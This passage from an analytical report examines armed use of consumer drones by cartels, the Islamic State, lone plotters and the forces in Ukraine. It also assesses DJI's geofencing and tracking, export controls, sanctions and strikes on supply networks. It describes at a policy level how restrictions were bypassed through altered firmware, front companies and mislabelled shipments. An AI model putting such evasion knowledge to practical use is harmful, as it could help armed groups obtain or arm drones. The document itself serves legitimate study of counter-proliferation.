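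The counts probably differ mainly because each source has a different standard of proof. Haugstvedt included an attack only if he could verify details such as its date, place and target, and he notes that Mexican officials report far higher totals without those details. NCITE used data from ACLED, a project that compiles conflict events largely from news reports and local partners. Such data miss attacks in remote areas and in places where cartel threats keep journalists quiet. Official totals might err the other way, for example by counting every device instead of every attack. News outlets also introduce errors when they repeat figures. Semanario ZETA describes all 221 of NCITE's incidents as lethal, which overstates the number of deadly attacks eightfold.

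These problems make it hard to say whether cartel drone attacks are still increasing. ACLED recorded at least 54 in the first eight months of 2026, a pace similar to the previous year's. In October the defence secretary called drones a national threat but said attacks had declined, and Aristegui Noticias' *Defensa reconoce amenaza nacional por ataques con drones* notes that he gave neither figures nor a period. Seizures don't show whether attacks are increasing either. Vanguardia's *Guerra de Chapitos y Mayos desborda uso de drones* (2026) reports that Sinaloa led the country with 66 drones seized between the start of 2025 and September 2026, but thousands of soldiers were deployed there to look for weapons, which may have raised the count.

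Global counts also mix consumer drones with much larger ones. Haugstvedt found 1,122 armed drone attacks by non-state groups between 2006 and 2023, with 91.3% in the Middle East and North Africa. Groups with ties to Iran carried out more than half. The Houthis alone carried out 431, many of them with long-range drones that are not sold to consumers. A few large users also dominate the yearly totals. Attacks fell from 252 in 2017 to 35 in 2018 as the Islamic State lost its cities, and reached 265 in 2023. The sources may explain some of the regional concentration. Haugstvedt used news alerts, a live conflict map and one analyst's collection of Islamic State attacks, all of which are likely to cover Iraq and Syria better than rural Myanmar.

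These biases affect the dates of first use less than the totals, because one well-documented attack is enough to show that a group has the capability. Still, if early attacks are missing from the data, the true lags would be longer than those in the table.

### Lone attackers

Individuals and small cells outside war zones have had the same drones on sale to them for more than a decade, but have done far less with them. Paterson and Khalil (2026), in *The ungoverned sky*, a policy brief for Australia's Lowy Institute, say that violent domestic plots involving drones have risen sharply over the past five years. They give examples instead of a yearly count:

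- In 2024 American authorities stopped two plots to use drones with explosives, one against a Pride parade in Phoenix and the other against a power station in Nashville.
- In October 2025 Belgian police foiled a jihadist plot against elected officials.
- In November 2025 police in Queensland arrested seven people who had 20 kilograms of explosive material and one drone with a bomb attached.

Dass (2026), in *Persistent Threat of Drone-Enabled Lone Actor Terrorism*, similarly concludes that most lone-attacker drone plots have failed to materialise, but that the intent to use drones is increasing. The suspects vary widely in ability. One was a British engineering PhD student who built a prototype with a 3D printer and meant to send it to the Islamic State. Another was a 14-year-old in Turkey who had manuals on drones and bomb-making.

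In many of these plots, the drone was used to support an attack rather than carry it out. A member of the Michigan National Guard who planned a mass shooting at a military base in 2025 used a DJI drone to study its entrances, according to Dass. The man who attacked two mosques in Christchurch in 2019 had also surveyed his targets with a drone, according to Paterson and Khalil. Surveillance requires only a camera drone and a little practice, so it avoids the problem of obtaining explosives. Counting these cases with attempted bombings makes armed use by individuals look more common than it is.

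The number of known plots is a poor guide to how many people have tried. Police may now look harder for drones, and prosecutors may mention them more prominently in court papers, so known plots could increase even if the actual number stayed the same. Some would-be attackers also give up without anyone noticing. But a successful drone bombing in a European or American city would be headline news, so the small number of reports probably reflects a small number of attacks.

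Organised groups have carried out far more armed drone attacks than individuals and cells, even allowing for bad data. NCITE counted an average of 44 a year by criminal groups in Mexico from 2021 to 2025, and the true figure is probably higher. The individuals and cells in these examples had access to similar aircraft, but police stopped nearly all of their planned drone bombings before take-off.

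## Did manufacturers' software restrictions stop armed use?

Software restrictions did little to stop organised groups and armies from arming consumer drones. They may have held back some careless or half-hearted users, but there is little evidence that they did. Most of the evidence concerns DJI, which had by far the largest market share and could change how its drones worked after selling them. The Center for the Study of the Drone's *Drones in Iraq and Syria* (2016) notes that various state and non-state groups flew DJI's Phantom in both countries. A restriction DJI added could therefore reach most of the drones an armed group was likely to buy.

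### How DJI could restrict a drone it had already sold

Geofencing was the oldest method. The drone finds its position by GPS, and software checks it against a map of restricted areas. Fortune (2015) reported that the app warns a pilot who is in or near such an area, and that the drone will not enter. DJI (2025) says it introduced the system in 2013 to keep pilots from straying into places such as airports and prisons. Many zones only produced a warning that the pilot could click through. For some others, customers could ask DJI to lift the block. According to Vice's *Why Is Drone Manufacturer DJI Trying to Fight ISIS?*, an employee reviewed each request, which could take several days.

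DJI delivered new restrictions through updates to its app and to the firmware, the built-in software that runs a drone's hardware. It could change its map of restricted zones at any time, but a new zone took effect only when the drone's owner next installed an update.

Activation required the owner to log in to a DJI account before the drone would work fully. In May 2017 DJI (2017) announced that owners would have to log in again after the next update, which it said would help them follow local flying rules. Anyone who didn't would lose the live camera picture and could fly no more than 50 metres away and 30 metres up, making the drone nearly useless for an attack. But DJI's *Statement on new Update Process for Activating the Software and Firmware* mentions only an email address and a password, so activation was a weak check on who was flying. DJI's *Application Activation and Aircraft Binding*,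 a guide for app developers, describes a stricter version for China, where users had to log in at least every three months and tie each aircraft to an account, so DJI could evidently have asked more of its customers elsewhere.

Broadcast identification makes a drone easier to find but does not restrict its flight. DJI launched its version, AeroScope, in October 2017 and compared it to a licence plate (DJI, 2017). The drone transmits a serial or registration number along with its position, height, speed and direction, and police or airport staff with a receiver can follow it on a map. The drone also transmits the pilot's location, according to DroneXL's *DJI accused of limiting use of Aeroscope for Ukrainian military*. To protect customers' privacy, DJI had the drones broadcast to nearby receivers instead of reporting to a central database.

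### The no-fly zones over Iraq and Syria

In late February 2017 DJI quietly added no-fly zones over large parts of Iraq and Syria. Engadget's *DJI grounded its drones in Iraq and Syria to lock out extremists* (2017) reports that Kevin Finisterre, an analyst of drone threats, spotted them in an app update. The National reported that the zones were dated 24 to 27 February, which coincided with a major offensive in Mosul. DJI would not say whether anyone had asked for them. In Vice News' *ISIS will no longer be able to use DJI drones as weapons*, a company spokeswoman said DJI had designed geofencing to advise pilots, not to stop people who wanted to misuse its products.

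The Islamic State's bombing campaign peaked that spring, after the zones appeared. About two months later, monitors were still reporting armed commercial drones around the Syrian town of Tabqa. Rassler quotes a soldier near Raqqa who told French journalists in June that drones had bombed his side three times that morning. He expected 15 or 16 attacks by nightfall, as on every other day.

Fighters also reportedly got round a no-fly zone over Mosul. Rassler attributes that zone to the US-led coalition, and it is unclear how it related to DJI's. He writes that it "remains to be seen" whether the workaround was effective, and separately that measures such as DJI's zones and activation rules "might not be foolproof".

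The zones did not end the campaign, but they may have helped a little by disabling some drones and keeping the peak lower than it would otherwise have been. Without a count of the flights they prevented, the size of any effect is a guess. Engadget pointed out that the group had built many of its drones from parts, and DJI's map did not affect those. The zones also covered most of Iraq and applied to everyone in it, and Engadget asked whether they would hinder Iraqi forces, who were flying converted drones of their own by April.

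Activation did not keep drones out of the war either. Conflict Armament Research traced nine commercial drones that the Islamic State had used, and several were bought in one country and activated in another before they reached Iraq or Syria. One was bought from an Indian website in August 2016. According to its activation record, it was in the United Kingdom that November, and it was found in the Iraqi town of Tal Afar soon afterwards. This case predates the tighter rules of May 2017, so it does not show whether they worked.

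### AeroScope in Ukraine

In March 2022 Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's minister for digital transformation, sent DJI an open letter, which DroneXL (2022) published in full. He wrote that Russian forces were using an extended version of AeroScope with a range of up to 50 kilometres. He asked DJI to block all its products bought and activated in Russia, Syria or Lebanon, and any in Ukraine that came from abroad. He also asked for a map of the DJI products operating in Ukraine.

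DJI replied that it had no such data, because it could not see users' locations or flights unless they submitted them. It offered to set up a geofence across the whole country if Ukraine formally requested one, but warned that this might not stop all flights. The geofence would apply to every DJI drone, because DJI had no reliable way to tell one army's drones from the other's. That made it a bad option for Ukraine, whose own troops depended on the same drones.

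Meanwhile, AeroScope was putting pilots in danger. An expert from Aerorozvidka, a Ukrainian drone organisation founded by hobbyists, told RFE/RL that Russian users of the system had targeted and killed Ukrainians. In DroneDJ (2022), a Ukrainian pilot said he knew three pilots from other units who had died in rocket strikes after the Russians tracked their drones. Both accounts come from the Ukrainian side, but they are consistent with each other and with what the system was built to do.

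DJI had supplied AeroScope to both countries and said it had never anticipated wartime use. It denied limiting Ukraine's receivers and said many of them still worked. DJI had also said that the signal was encrypted, but it had to withdraw that claim after Finisterre proved otherwise that March (DroneXL, 2022). Researchers at CASA, a cybersecurity centre at Ruhr University Bochum, likewise found that practically anyone could read the pilot's location. Anyone with the technical skill could therefore get information that DJI had promised to police and other authorised bodies.

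### The halt to sales

On 26 April 2022 DJI suspended all business in Russia and Ukraine. In its official statement, DJI (2022) said only that it was reassessing its compliance requirements. A spokesperson declined to give Caixin a specific reason but said the review covered laws including China's Export Control Law (*Drone-Maker DJI Temporarily Stops Doing Business in Russia and Ukraine*, 2022). *Chinese drone maker DJI has suspended sales in both Ukraine and Russia* (Gordon, 2022) quotes the company as saying that it "abhors any use of our drones to cause harm" and was making a statement about its principles. Both compliance and principle may have motivated the suspension, and outsiders cannot tell which mattered more.

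DJI drones kept reaching the war in Ukraine after the suspension. Faine Greenwood, a researcher who documents drone use in the war largely from social media videos, had examined more than 1,000 cases by March 2023 and could identify the type of drone in half of them. More than half of those were DJI models, according to NPR's *A Chinese drone for hobbyists plays a crucial role* (2023). Some of these drones were probably in Ukraine before the suspension, and the sample is skewed because soldiers choose which videos to post. But DJI told NPR it had seen reports of people buying its products off the shelf in other countries and taking them to the war, and said it could not influence how people used them after that. In July 2025, more than three years after the suspension, The Record's *Cyberattack deals blow to Russian firmware used to repurpose civilian drones* reported that both sides were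 still getting DJI drones through third parties.

After direct sales to two countries stopped, any electronics shop in a neighbouring country could still supply drones. The halt may have made drones more expensive or slower to get, but Greenwood's videos could not show whether it did.

### Why the restrictions leaked

The restrictions were software on a device the user owned, so anyone with enough skill and time could try to change them. DJI spokesman Adam Lisberg told Vice in 2017 that people could go online and find ways to defeat geofencing. He said the company had not wanted an arms race with everyone who might misuse its drones.

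Russian volunteers later removed the restrictions on a large scale. Shakirov's *Hackers Disrupt Russia's Drone Weaponization Network* describes a group that released altered software for a DJI camera drone in July 2023, removing the flight limits and the identification broadcast. Within about a year, more than 400 service centres were installing it. The group claimed 90,000 converted drones by August 2024 and 250,000 by the end of May 2025. Sam Bendett, an expert Shakirov cites, questioned the earlier figure and argued that nobody could verify it. Shakirov thinks such numbers are plausible because each centre would need to convert only one or two drones a day.

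The service centres meant that only a few developers had to understand DJI's software, and soldiers just had to hand over their drones. Most armed groups could not run a network of that size, but a group with a few dozen drones would not need one.

The volunteers created their own chokepoint. They installed the software only through their terminals, partly to keep it from the Ukrainians, and the terminals depended on central servers. In July 2025 unidentified hackers broke into those servers, and the group told its centres to stop using the terminals. Shakirov estimated that the pause could delay 500 to 560 drones a day, although other altered software was available.

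People who built their own drones did not need to alter DJI's software, because no manufacturer could restrict those drones. Many hobby flight controllers run open-source software, which anyone can read, change and share. 404 Media's *Ukraine's Massive Drone Attack Was Powered by Open Source Software* reports that Ukraine's June 2025 attack on Russian bomber bases relied on ArduPilot, a nearly 20-year-old open-source autopilot popular with hobbyists. The Polish research institute OSW (2025) expected Ukraine to produce more than 4.5 million drones that year, including over 2 million FPV drones. DJI does not control the many kinds of software these drones run.

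DJI's restrictions probably caused little of this shift, because FPV drones were attractive anyway for their price and precision. One exception is the R18, an eight-rotor bomber that Aerorozvidka first flew in 2019. The organisation told RFE/RL that it had developed its own drones largely because of the AeroScope tracking system. The R18 can drop up to 5 kilograms of explosives, far more than the grenade that a typical camera drone carries, so AeroScope led a skilled group to build a more powerful weapon.

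### Did they stop careless users?

DJI says in its defence that it never designed geofencing for determined attackers. Even a weak block stops a hobbyist who doesn't know there is an airport nearby, because they have no wish to get round it. It could also stop someone who has a passing impulse to fly over a prison and gives up when the drone won't take off.

Software restrictions plausibly stopped some armed use, but there is little direct evidence. In 2017, DJI spokesman Adam Lisberg had no figures on how many unlocking requests the company had approved or rejected. Lone attackers' bombing plots rarely tested the restrictions, because police stopped nearly all of them before take-off. Restrictions based on a map of sensitive sites also would not protect a private home like the one Jason Muzzicato attacked in 2019.

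The restrictions had drawbacks for DJI and its lawful customers. Lisberg was sure the company had lost business to makers whose drones had no such limits. In January 2025 DJI stopped blocking flights in the United States and turned its no-fly zones into warning zones based on data from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). In these zones, the pilot sees an alert and decides whether to continue. DJI had begun the same change in the UK and several EU countries a year earlier.

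DJI explained the change in *DJI's GEO System Is An Education - Not Enforcement - Tool*. It said that aviation authorities hold the pilot responsible, and that in more than a decade they had not made geofencing compulsory, choosing instead measures such as Remote ID, which requires drones to broadcast an identity. It also said the old system delayed lawful pilots, including emergency services, who could get the FAA's approval within moments but still had to wait for DJI's.

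DJI added that the European change had produced "no evidence of increased risk". Europe could provide a useful before-and-after test of geofencing, but DJI published no figures to support its claim and had an interest in the answer. Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* (2025) raised more concern, particularly about drones under 250 grams, which would lose the block and need not broadcast an identity. It cited a small DJI drone that had damaged a plane fighting the Los Angeles wildfires the week before. The collision shows how much harm one careless flight can do, but the US change cannot have caused it because the change came later.

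Casual misusers probably still fly DJI drones. In August 2026, TechRadar's *US Air Force buys banned DJI drones for nuclear missile training* reported that a missile base was buying them to practise against the "most statistically probable real-world threat". Someone who flies a drone over a base's fence on a whim is unlikely to have built it or altered its software. A built-in software block might still stop that person, but in the United States DJI's app now only gives a warning.

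## What did export controls on drones and parts achieve?

Export controls did not stop buyers determined to arm consumer drones from getting the drones or the parts to build them. They did make some parts more expensive and harder to find, which probably hurt Ukraine more than Russia. In principle, export controls were a more promising way to prevent misuse than DJI's software restrictions, because they apply before the buyer has the goods and can cover parts as well as finished drones.

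Most of the evidence concerns Russia, Ukraine and Iran, because investigators have spent years tracing their supplies. It applies less well to cartels and insurgents, who need far fewer drones and can often buy them in ordinary shops.

### Why the older lists missed consumer drones

*Tracking the Components of Missiles and UAVs Used by Russia in Ukraine* (Hayes, 2025) traces most entries on national export lists to four international arrangements. Two of these matter for drones. The International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS) published the analysis together with field research by Conflict Armament Research.

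The Missile Technology Control Regime was set up in 1987 to stop the spread of systems that could deliver weapons of mass destruction. Its strictest category covers missiles and drones that can carry 500 kilograms more than 300 kilometres, and members are supposed to refuse nearly all such exports. Members have more discretion over systems with the same range but a smaller payload. The regime has no legal force. China never joined, although it said it would restrict missile exports in line with the rules.

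Consumer drones fall far below these limits. A drone with a 40-minute battery would have to average 450 kilometres per hour to travel 300 kilometres. The fastest DJI model in the comparison of 22 reaches about 140 kilometres per hour.

The Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional arms and dual-use goods, came much closer. In January 2026, the US entry for civilian drones, which appears to follow Wassenaar's, covered drones that could fly out of the operator's sight for at least an hour (Federal Register, 2026). It also covered drones that could fly for 30 to 60 minutes if they could take off and stay stable in gusts of 46.3 kilometres per hour. China's list has the same two tests. According to *The FCC Didn't Catch Everything* (chinatechbite, 2026), a translated analysis by a Chinese export-compliance account, DJI's Mavic 3 Pro and Air 3 generally don't meet them, and neither does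 the much larger Matrice 400.

Lower thresholds would have caught more drones, but they could not have separated the dangerous ones from the rest, because a customs officer sees the same camera drone whoever ordered it. EU law treats an aircraft as military if it was specially designed or modified for military use. Hayes points out that many drones don't fit that description until someone arms them, usually just before the attack, and that the explosive may be the only military part.

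### China's rules from 2023 to 2026

China's export controls matter more than any other country's. China has about 80% of the world market for multirotor drones and their parts, according to *Drones*, a study for the British defence institute RUSI (Tollast, 2025).

In July 2023 China announced export controls on certain drone engines, payloads, radio equipment and anti-drone systems, according to JURIST's *China heightens drone export regulations amid global concerns* (2023). It also announced a temporary control on some consumer drones, which could last at most two years, according to the Hong Kong Trade and Industry Department's *Commercial Information Circular No. 539/2023* (2023). The temporary control covered drones that could fly for at least 30 minutes, weighed more than 7 kilograms at take-off or 4 kilograms empty, and had certain other features, according to the Flanders-China Chamber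 of Commerce's *China to impose export controls on UAVs effective September 1*. Folding camera drones are lighter, typically weighing about a kilogram or less.

China dropped the temporary control after one year. Xinhua's *China's commerce ministry adjusts UAV export controls* (2024) reports that the same revision changed the standards for thermal-imaging devices and target-marking lasers and added controls on high-precision motion sensors. It also banned exporting unlisted civilian drones if the exporter knows or should know that they will be used for military purposes, terrorism or weapons of mass destruction. Whether an ordinary camera drone could be legally exported therefore depended on the buyer's intended use and what the seller knew or should have known about it.

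The export controls mostly cover high-performance parts. Chinatechbite mentions engines above 16 kilowatts, and radio equipment that has a range of more than 50 kilometres or can control more than ten aircraft from one station. The controls usually don't cover the ordinary batteries, low-power motors, standard cameras and short-range video transmitters that make up most of a typical FPV drone.

In 2026 China aimed its export controls at the United States. In June it added ten American organisations to its control list, including the drone makers Red Cat and Teal, according to Thomson Reuters' *China publishes decision adding 10 US entities to export control list* (2026). Teal had supplied a couple of hundred quadcopters to Ukraine. Announcement No. 34, issued on 5 August, requires officials to review every export of listed drones, key components and related technology to the United States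 case by case, and exporters can no longer use simplified licensing, according to Xinhua's *China strengthens export controls on drone-related dual-use items to U.S* (2026).

The announcement is not a ban, and it added no products to the list. McNabb (2026), in *China Tightens Drone Export Controls, Adding New Pressure to U.S. Supply Chains*, expects slower deliveries rather than immediate shortages. The rule singles out one country and came soon after that country restricted Chinese drones, so it looks more like a move in a trade dispute than an attempt to keep drones from armed groups. Chinatechbite calls it a countermeasure, though China's stated reasons were national security and non-proliferation.

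### American rules on imports and exports

On 22 December 2025, the FCC (2025) added foreign-made drones and their critical components to its list of equipment that poses an unacceptable security risk. The security agencies behind the decision cited possible attacks, spying, data theft and dependence on foreign factories. New models on the list cannot get the radio approval they need for sale in the United States. Owners can keep flying the drones they have, and shops can still import and sell models that the FCC had already approved, so an American who wants to misuse a DJI drone can still buy one of those models.

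In August 2026 the United States added tariffs of 25% on most imported drones weighing up to 25 kilograms and 100% on heavier ones and on those with thermal imagers, with lower rates for some allies. On the same day, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) loosened US export controls on drones, raising the flight-time threshold for national security controls from 30 minutes to three hours and dropping the wind-gust test.

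The agency in effect admitted that the old threshold had failed. According to DLA Piper's *Two US drone actions reshape export controls and import tariffs* (2026), it reasoned that universities and open-source communities now openly teach people how to build drones that fly for an hour or more, so the controls were ineffective and mainly burdened American companies. The administration also wanted those companies to sell more drones abroad, which gave it a reason to reach this conclusion. An earlier, smaller relaxation in January was expected to save only 30 licence applications a year, so that part of the old rule can't have been stopping much trade.

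The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) still restricts drone sales to military users in China, Russia and several other countries, and exports of drones with a range of at least 300 kilometres. According to Arnold & Porter's *BIS Issues Final Rule Easing Drone Export Controls* (2026), it also kept controls on drones that carry certain lasers, thermal imagers or navigation systems, because an adversary could buy a cheap drone and remove the valuable sensor.

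### What investigators found

Conflict Armament Research inspects weapons where they landed in Ukraine, photographs the markings on their parts and asks the manufacturers who bought them. Between February 2022 and April 2025 it documented well over 12,000 components from Russian, Iranian and North Korean weapons and sent more than 1,500 tracing requests. In a sample of 3,211 components from Russian weapons, about 68% of those in drones were foreign, compared with 53% in missiles. The team also identified the brand of more than 1,400 components in 20 Shahed-type drones, which Iran designed and Russia now builds, and all but 15 of those components were foreign.

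Supply lines could also be fast. Investigators found that a Shahed recovered in Ukraine on 22 April 2023 contained a power converter that a Chinese company had made that January. The converter had been sold, shipped, built into the drone and launched in a little over three months.

These weapons are much larger than consumer drones, and investigators could examine only the wreckage they could reach. But the supply chains overlap. Tollast notes that cameras made for FPV drones have been found in Russia's Shaheds, and that another Russian attack drone uses a processor common in hobby flight controllers. Hayes himself thinks small hobby drones and their parts are so widespread that export controls on them would probably be impractical.

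In an undercover inquiry in March 2026, researchers from the investigative group Nordsint posed as a Russian client and told Chinese companies that the goods were for military use, which China's rules forbid. Their partner, the news outlet The Insider, checked Russian customs data. About ten sellers were willing to supply fibre-optic cable, radio modems, cameras, radar or other equipment. One sent an invoice of more than $700,000 for 500 spools of drone cable and some targeting modules. Another already rented warehouse space in Moscow. A third had shipped goods worth more than $10 million to Russia in three months, declared as bicycles and bicycle parts.

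Nordsint's inquiry shows that a buyer who openly announced a forbidden purpose could find several Chinese sellers willing to break the rules. Nordsint obtained offers and invoices but no deliveries, and it doesn't report how many companies refused, so the inquiry can't show what share of Chinese sellers would break the rules.

Chinese customs data support the same conclusion. Ruban's *China continues supplying drone components to Russia and Iran despite sanctions* summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation from May 2026 that found Chinese companies were shipping hundreds of containers of engines and other dual-use goods to the two countries. Exporters had previously mislabelled some shipments on purpose but now sent most of them openly. Customs records can undercount this trade because they miss drone parts declared as bicycles, and they can overcount it because some of the engines and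 batteries they show presumably go to civilian customers.

### One supply network, sanctioned and replaced

Export controls cover types of goods, whereas sanctions bar dealings with named people and companies. In 2024 the US Treasury sanctioned a group of Hong Kong shell companies (firms that exist mainly on paper) linked to Hamed Dehghan, who ran a company in Tehran that was important in supplying Iran's drone and missile programmes. According to Ruban, it took him less than a year to start working behind a different group of Hong Kong firms. The Treasury then imposed another round of sanctions.

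The first round made it risky for banks and suppliers to deal with the named firms, but it left in place the factories that made the parts, the customer in Iran and the man who connected them. Dehghan only had to replace company registrations and bank accounts. Conflict Armament Research notes that a Hong Kong company doesn't need a physical office or an owner who lives there.

Replacing the firms probably took much less than a year, because outsiders usually notice a new front company some time after it starts trading. Some of the new firms may have existed before the old ones were sanctioned. Investigators have to establish who is behind each company before they can act, so rebuilding such a network may take less work than exposing it. However, Ruban gives no figures for the shipments Dehghan lost or the extra money he spent, which could have been substantial.

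Other buyers also found replacements quickly. KB Navis, which makes satellite-navigation units for Russian missiles, stopped buying from Europe immediately after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, while its trade with a company in China rose. It had already been importing from China and Hong Kong before the war, so it had little of its supply chain to rebuild. The case closest to consumer drones is Aeromotus, a reseller in the United Arab Emirates. The US Treasury sanctioned it in April 2023 for supplying DJI products to Russian importers. More than two years later, the Russian and Ukrainian armies were still getting DJI drones through third parties.

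A small armed group would lack Dehghan's money and contacts, and might need longer to rebuild a network like his. But it would rarely need such a network, because it can get a few dozen quadcopters by sending several people to different shops.

### Why the controls leaked

Most of the parts were too ordinary to track. Conflict Armament Research asked a European manufacturer about a relay, an electrical switch, found in a North Korean missile. The company said it made the part in bulk for many industries, without serial numbers, and sold it through several distributors. It could not track later sales, some of which took place online. Other manufacturers and governments often replied that the part had not been under export control at the time of sale.

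There were also many sellers, but Conflict Armament Research traced hundreds of supply chains to just a handful of large distributors. Watching those few companies closely might achieve more than asking every manufacturer to be careful. But Hayes notes that the manufacturer often has the information that would expose a suspicious order, while the distributor who receives the order does not.

The larger problem is that many of the restricted goods come from factories and distributors outside the coalition of 39 countries that restricts exports to Russia. The G7 and the EU publish a list of the goods most likely to end up in Russian weapons, and it covered more than 90% of the components in a check of three types of missile and drone. But since 2022, many of the supply chains for these goods have started in or passed through mainland China or Hong Kong.

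Sellers also struggle to verify how a buyer will use the goods. Even an honest exporter may be unable to tell a farm-equipment dealer from a front company, and dishonest exporters can avoid asking. But when Nordsint told sellers the purpose in its inquiry, they were still willing to sell. Better checks on buyers would not have been enough, because some sellers evidently did not expect their own government to punish them.

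Several sellers worried about payment. One feared that banks would block money from "sensitive countries", and another said that payments in dollars for goods with a Russian delivery address often came back. This fits research on online crime, which found that payment channels are harder to replace than accounts or servers. But the sellers had alternatives, including a Russian bank and cryptocurrency.

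China says it consistently enforces its export controls, and Conflict Armament Research found no evidence that the Chinese authorities knew about the diversions it traced. Still, the government has been able to stop exports when it wanted to. Tollast describes it withholding batteries from the American drone maker Skydio in December 2024, and cites reports that officials pressed Chinese companies to limit sales to Ukraine. These cases suggest that China could have done more to restrict supplies to Russia, but they don't prove it could have cut them off, because blocking one well-known customer is much easier than policing thousands of small factories.

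### Higher prices, shortages and Chinese leverage

The controls had effects. Tollast interviewed 18 experts on drone design, manufacturing and use, mostly between May and October 2025, and also used public sources. He cites reports that some component prices had tripled by early 2024, a few months after China's first rules took effect. Both armies were also buying as many parts as they could, so it is unclear how much of the increase the rules caused.

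One vendor told Nordsint that the price of fibre-optic cable had jumped from $13 to $30 per kilometre in early 2026. Ukraine had knocked out Russia's main fibre plant in April 2025, and Russia's imports rose from no more than 1% of world production to 10.5%. Attacks on the plant and wartime demand probably explain more of the price increase than export controls do.

Shortages affected the two sides unevenly. A Ukrainian drone operator told Tollast about an attempt to buy Chinese drones through a third country in late 2022, which failed when the Russians won a bidding war. Other Ukrainians said that sellers had accepted their offers for fibre-optic cable and then sold it to Russian buyers. In the first half of 2024, China's direct drone shipments to Russia were worth $14.5 million, 72 times as much as its direct sales to Ukraine. That would put direct sales to Ukraine at about $200,000, a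 tiny amount compared with what Ukraine was buying through other countries. The ratio is therefore better evidence of who could buy directly than of how many drones each army received.

Ukrainian officials said that US arms-export regulations made it harder to buy some Western drones, which increased Ukraine's dependence on Chinese ones.

Avoiding Chinese parts is possible but expensive. In 2025 a flight controller and speed controller that met American procurement rules together cost more than $180, compared with $70 for a similar Chinese set. Tollast's sources put motor magnets and some video chips from outside China at up to ten times the Chinese price. These price gaps give China leverage by making a threat to cut off supplies more serious. China is also scrutinising or limiting Ukraine's access to magnets, and it restricts exports of germanium, which is used in thermal cameras.

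Using that leverage encourages customers to find other suppliers. Ukraine now assembles its own flight controllers, though often with Chinese chips, and makes a fairly low-resolution thermal camera for FPV drones. Russia seems to have responded to Western sanctions in a similar way. Conflict Armament Research took apart one Kh-69 cruise missile and found that Russian companies had made 29% of the components dating from 2021, but 94% of those from 2024. One missile is a small sample, and it is an expensive weapon rather than a cheap drone.

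### Denial, delay and cost

The controls failed to deny drones to either army. Ukraine assembled around 600,000 FPV drones in 2023 and was planning for millions in 2025, when China's rules had been in force for more than a year. There is no well-documented case of an armed group giving up drones because of an export control. Hayes thinks the Missile Technology Control Regime has been largely effective in its original purpose, but that purpose concerns large systems that few countries can make, which is not true of parts for small drones.

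The record on delay is more mixed. KB Navis replaced a supplier almost immediately, and Dehghan did so in less than a year. A few weeks without cable or batteries can matter a great deal to a brigade under attack, so short delays may have changed the outcome of some battles. They did not cause a lasting shortage, since Ukraine's output kept growing.

The clearest effect of the controls was to raise the cost of drones, but drones were so cheap that armies could absorb the increase. If every part of a $500 FPV drone tripled in price, the drone would cost $1,500, still far less than the $250,000 guided anti-tank missile that Tollast uses for comparison. A cartel that wanted 20 such drones would pay an extra $20,000, which is unlikely to stop it. The same increase could deter a poor group or a lone attacker, but they would more likely buy a finished camera drone, and most of those are not on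 China's control list.

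## What did limit the harm from armed consumer drones?

DJI's software restrictions and the export controls targeted drones and their parts, which buyers could usually replace. Measures that targeted the people running a drone programme, the explosives, or the drone in flight seem to have done more to limit harm. However, several things tended to change at once, so it is often hard to tell how much each measure helped.

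### Air strikes and lost territory

The Islamic State's campaign is the best-documented case of a large drone programme collapsing. Hennigan (2017) reported in *Islamic State's Drone Operation Faltering, But U.S. Commanders See Broader Danger Ahead* that sightings of the group's drones fell from more than 60 earlier in the year to seven in September 2017, and that American officials credited that summer's air strikes.

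The US military also publicised the deaths of individual specialists. CENTCOM's *Strikes Kill ISIS Drone Experts* (2017) describes strikes in eastern Syria that killed a drone developer and two men who made and modified drones, and destroyed the developer's workshop. Those strikes took place between 12 and 14 September, too late to explain most of the decline.

The group was also running out of places to fly drones from. It had lost Mosul in early July, along with the factories and stores there. Fewer battles may have meant fewer soldiers in a position to report a drone. However, the BBC's *IS tried to build pulse jet-powered drones* dates the group's territorial defeat to March 2019, 18 months after its drones had nearly vanished. It still held some land during that time, so shrinking territory probably doesn't fully explain the decline.

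The loss of territory better explains why the programme never recovered. Ukrainian courses turn beginners into pilots within weeks or months, so a group that still held cities could probably have trained new pilots and rebuilt its workshops by 2018. Instead, Haugstvedt counted only 35 armed drone attacks by all non-state groups that year. Judging by the timing, I think the strikes sped up the collapse, and losing the cities prevented a recovery. Rassler adds that the group's enemies had learned to expect drones and were getting more equipment to stop them.

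### The brothers' buying network

Police action against the group's suppliers fits the timing less well. Siful Haque Sujan, a Bangladeshi who had lived in Britain and moved to Syria in 2014, ran a buying network with his older brother, Ataul Haque Sobuj. Sujan was behind the orders that nine North American companies received in 2014 and 2015.

The sellers had some grounds for suspicion. On a single day in March 2015, one company received 12 orders from Sujan for the same batch of drone parts, worth more than $16,000 in total. He wanted all of them sent to Şanlıurfa, a Turkish city about an hour's drive from a border town that the Islamic State controlled. Rassler thinks the purchases were legal. Routine checks did stop two deliveries. One seller cancelled an order because the delivery address did not match the payment account, and Turkish authorities intercepted a parcel of rocketry equipment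 and returned it.

Conflict Armament Research's *Red Flags and Choke Points* (2020) follows several shipments to a small mobile phone business in Şanlıurfa. Turkish police arrested its owner and six other men in July 2015. The owner's brother denied that the business had ever sold anything to the Islamic State, and Conflict Armament Research found no evidence that the family knowingly helped the group.

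In December 2015 an air strike killed Sujan in Raqqa. Within days, police in Britain, Bangladesh and the United States arrested at least seven people connected to the network. But Sobuj had moved to Spain a few months earlier. According to Spanish police, he set up a company there to recreate the network under another name, with the same suppliers and contacts, and used it to send drones to the Islamic State. This lasted until September 2017, when police arrested him in Spain, 11 people in Bangladesh and a man in Denmark.

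So the first arrests came about a year before the bombing campaign escalated, and the second came after it had collapsed. The arrests may have reduced the number of drones the group could buy, but there is no public estimate of the reduction. The dates show only that losing Sujan and his associates did not prevent the campaign.

The arrests had a clearer benefit, unrelated to drones. The brothers had sent more than $8,000 to Mohamed Elshinawy in Maryland for an attack in the United States, and federal agents arrested him the day after Sujan died. In April 2020 a Spanish court convicted Sobuj of sending money for that purpose. Funding a terrorist attack may have been easier to prosecute than buying hobby parts, which usually isn't a serious crime.

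*Identifying and Characterizing Cartel Drone Supply Chain Pathways* (Doctor and Elson, 2026) recommends a similar approach against Mexican cartels. Because drones and most of their parts are legal goods, it proposes targeting the trusted buyers, technical specialists, workshops and parcel routes that a drone programme keeps depending on. This seems right, but Sobuj's move to Spain shows why it matters to catch the organisers together, since one experienced buyer who stays free can keep the contacts and register a new company.

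### Tracing captured drones

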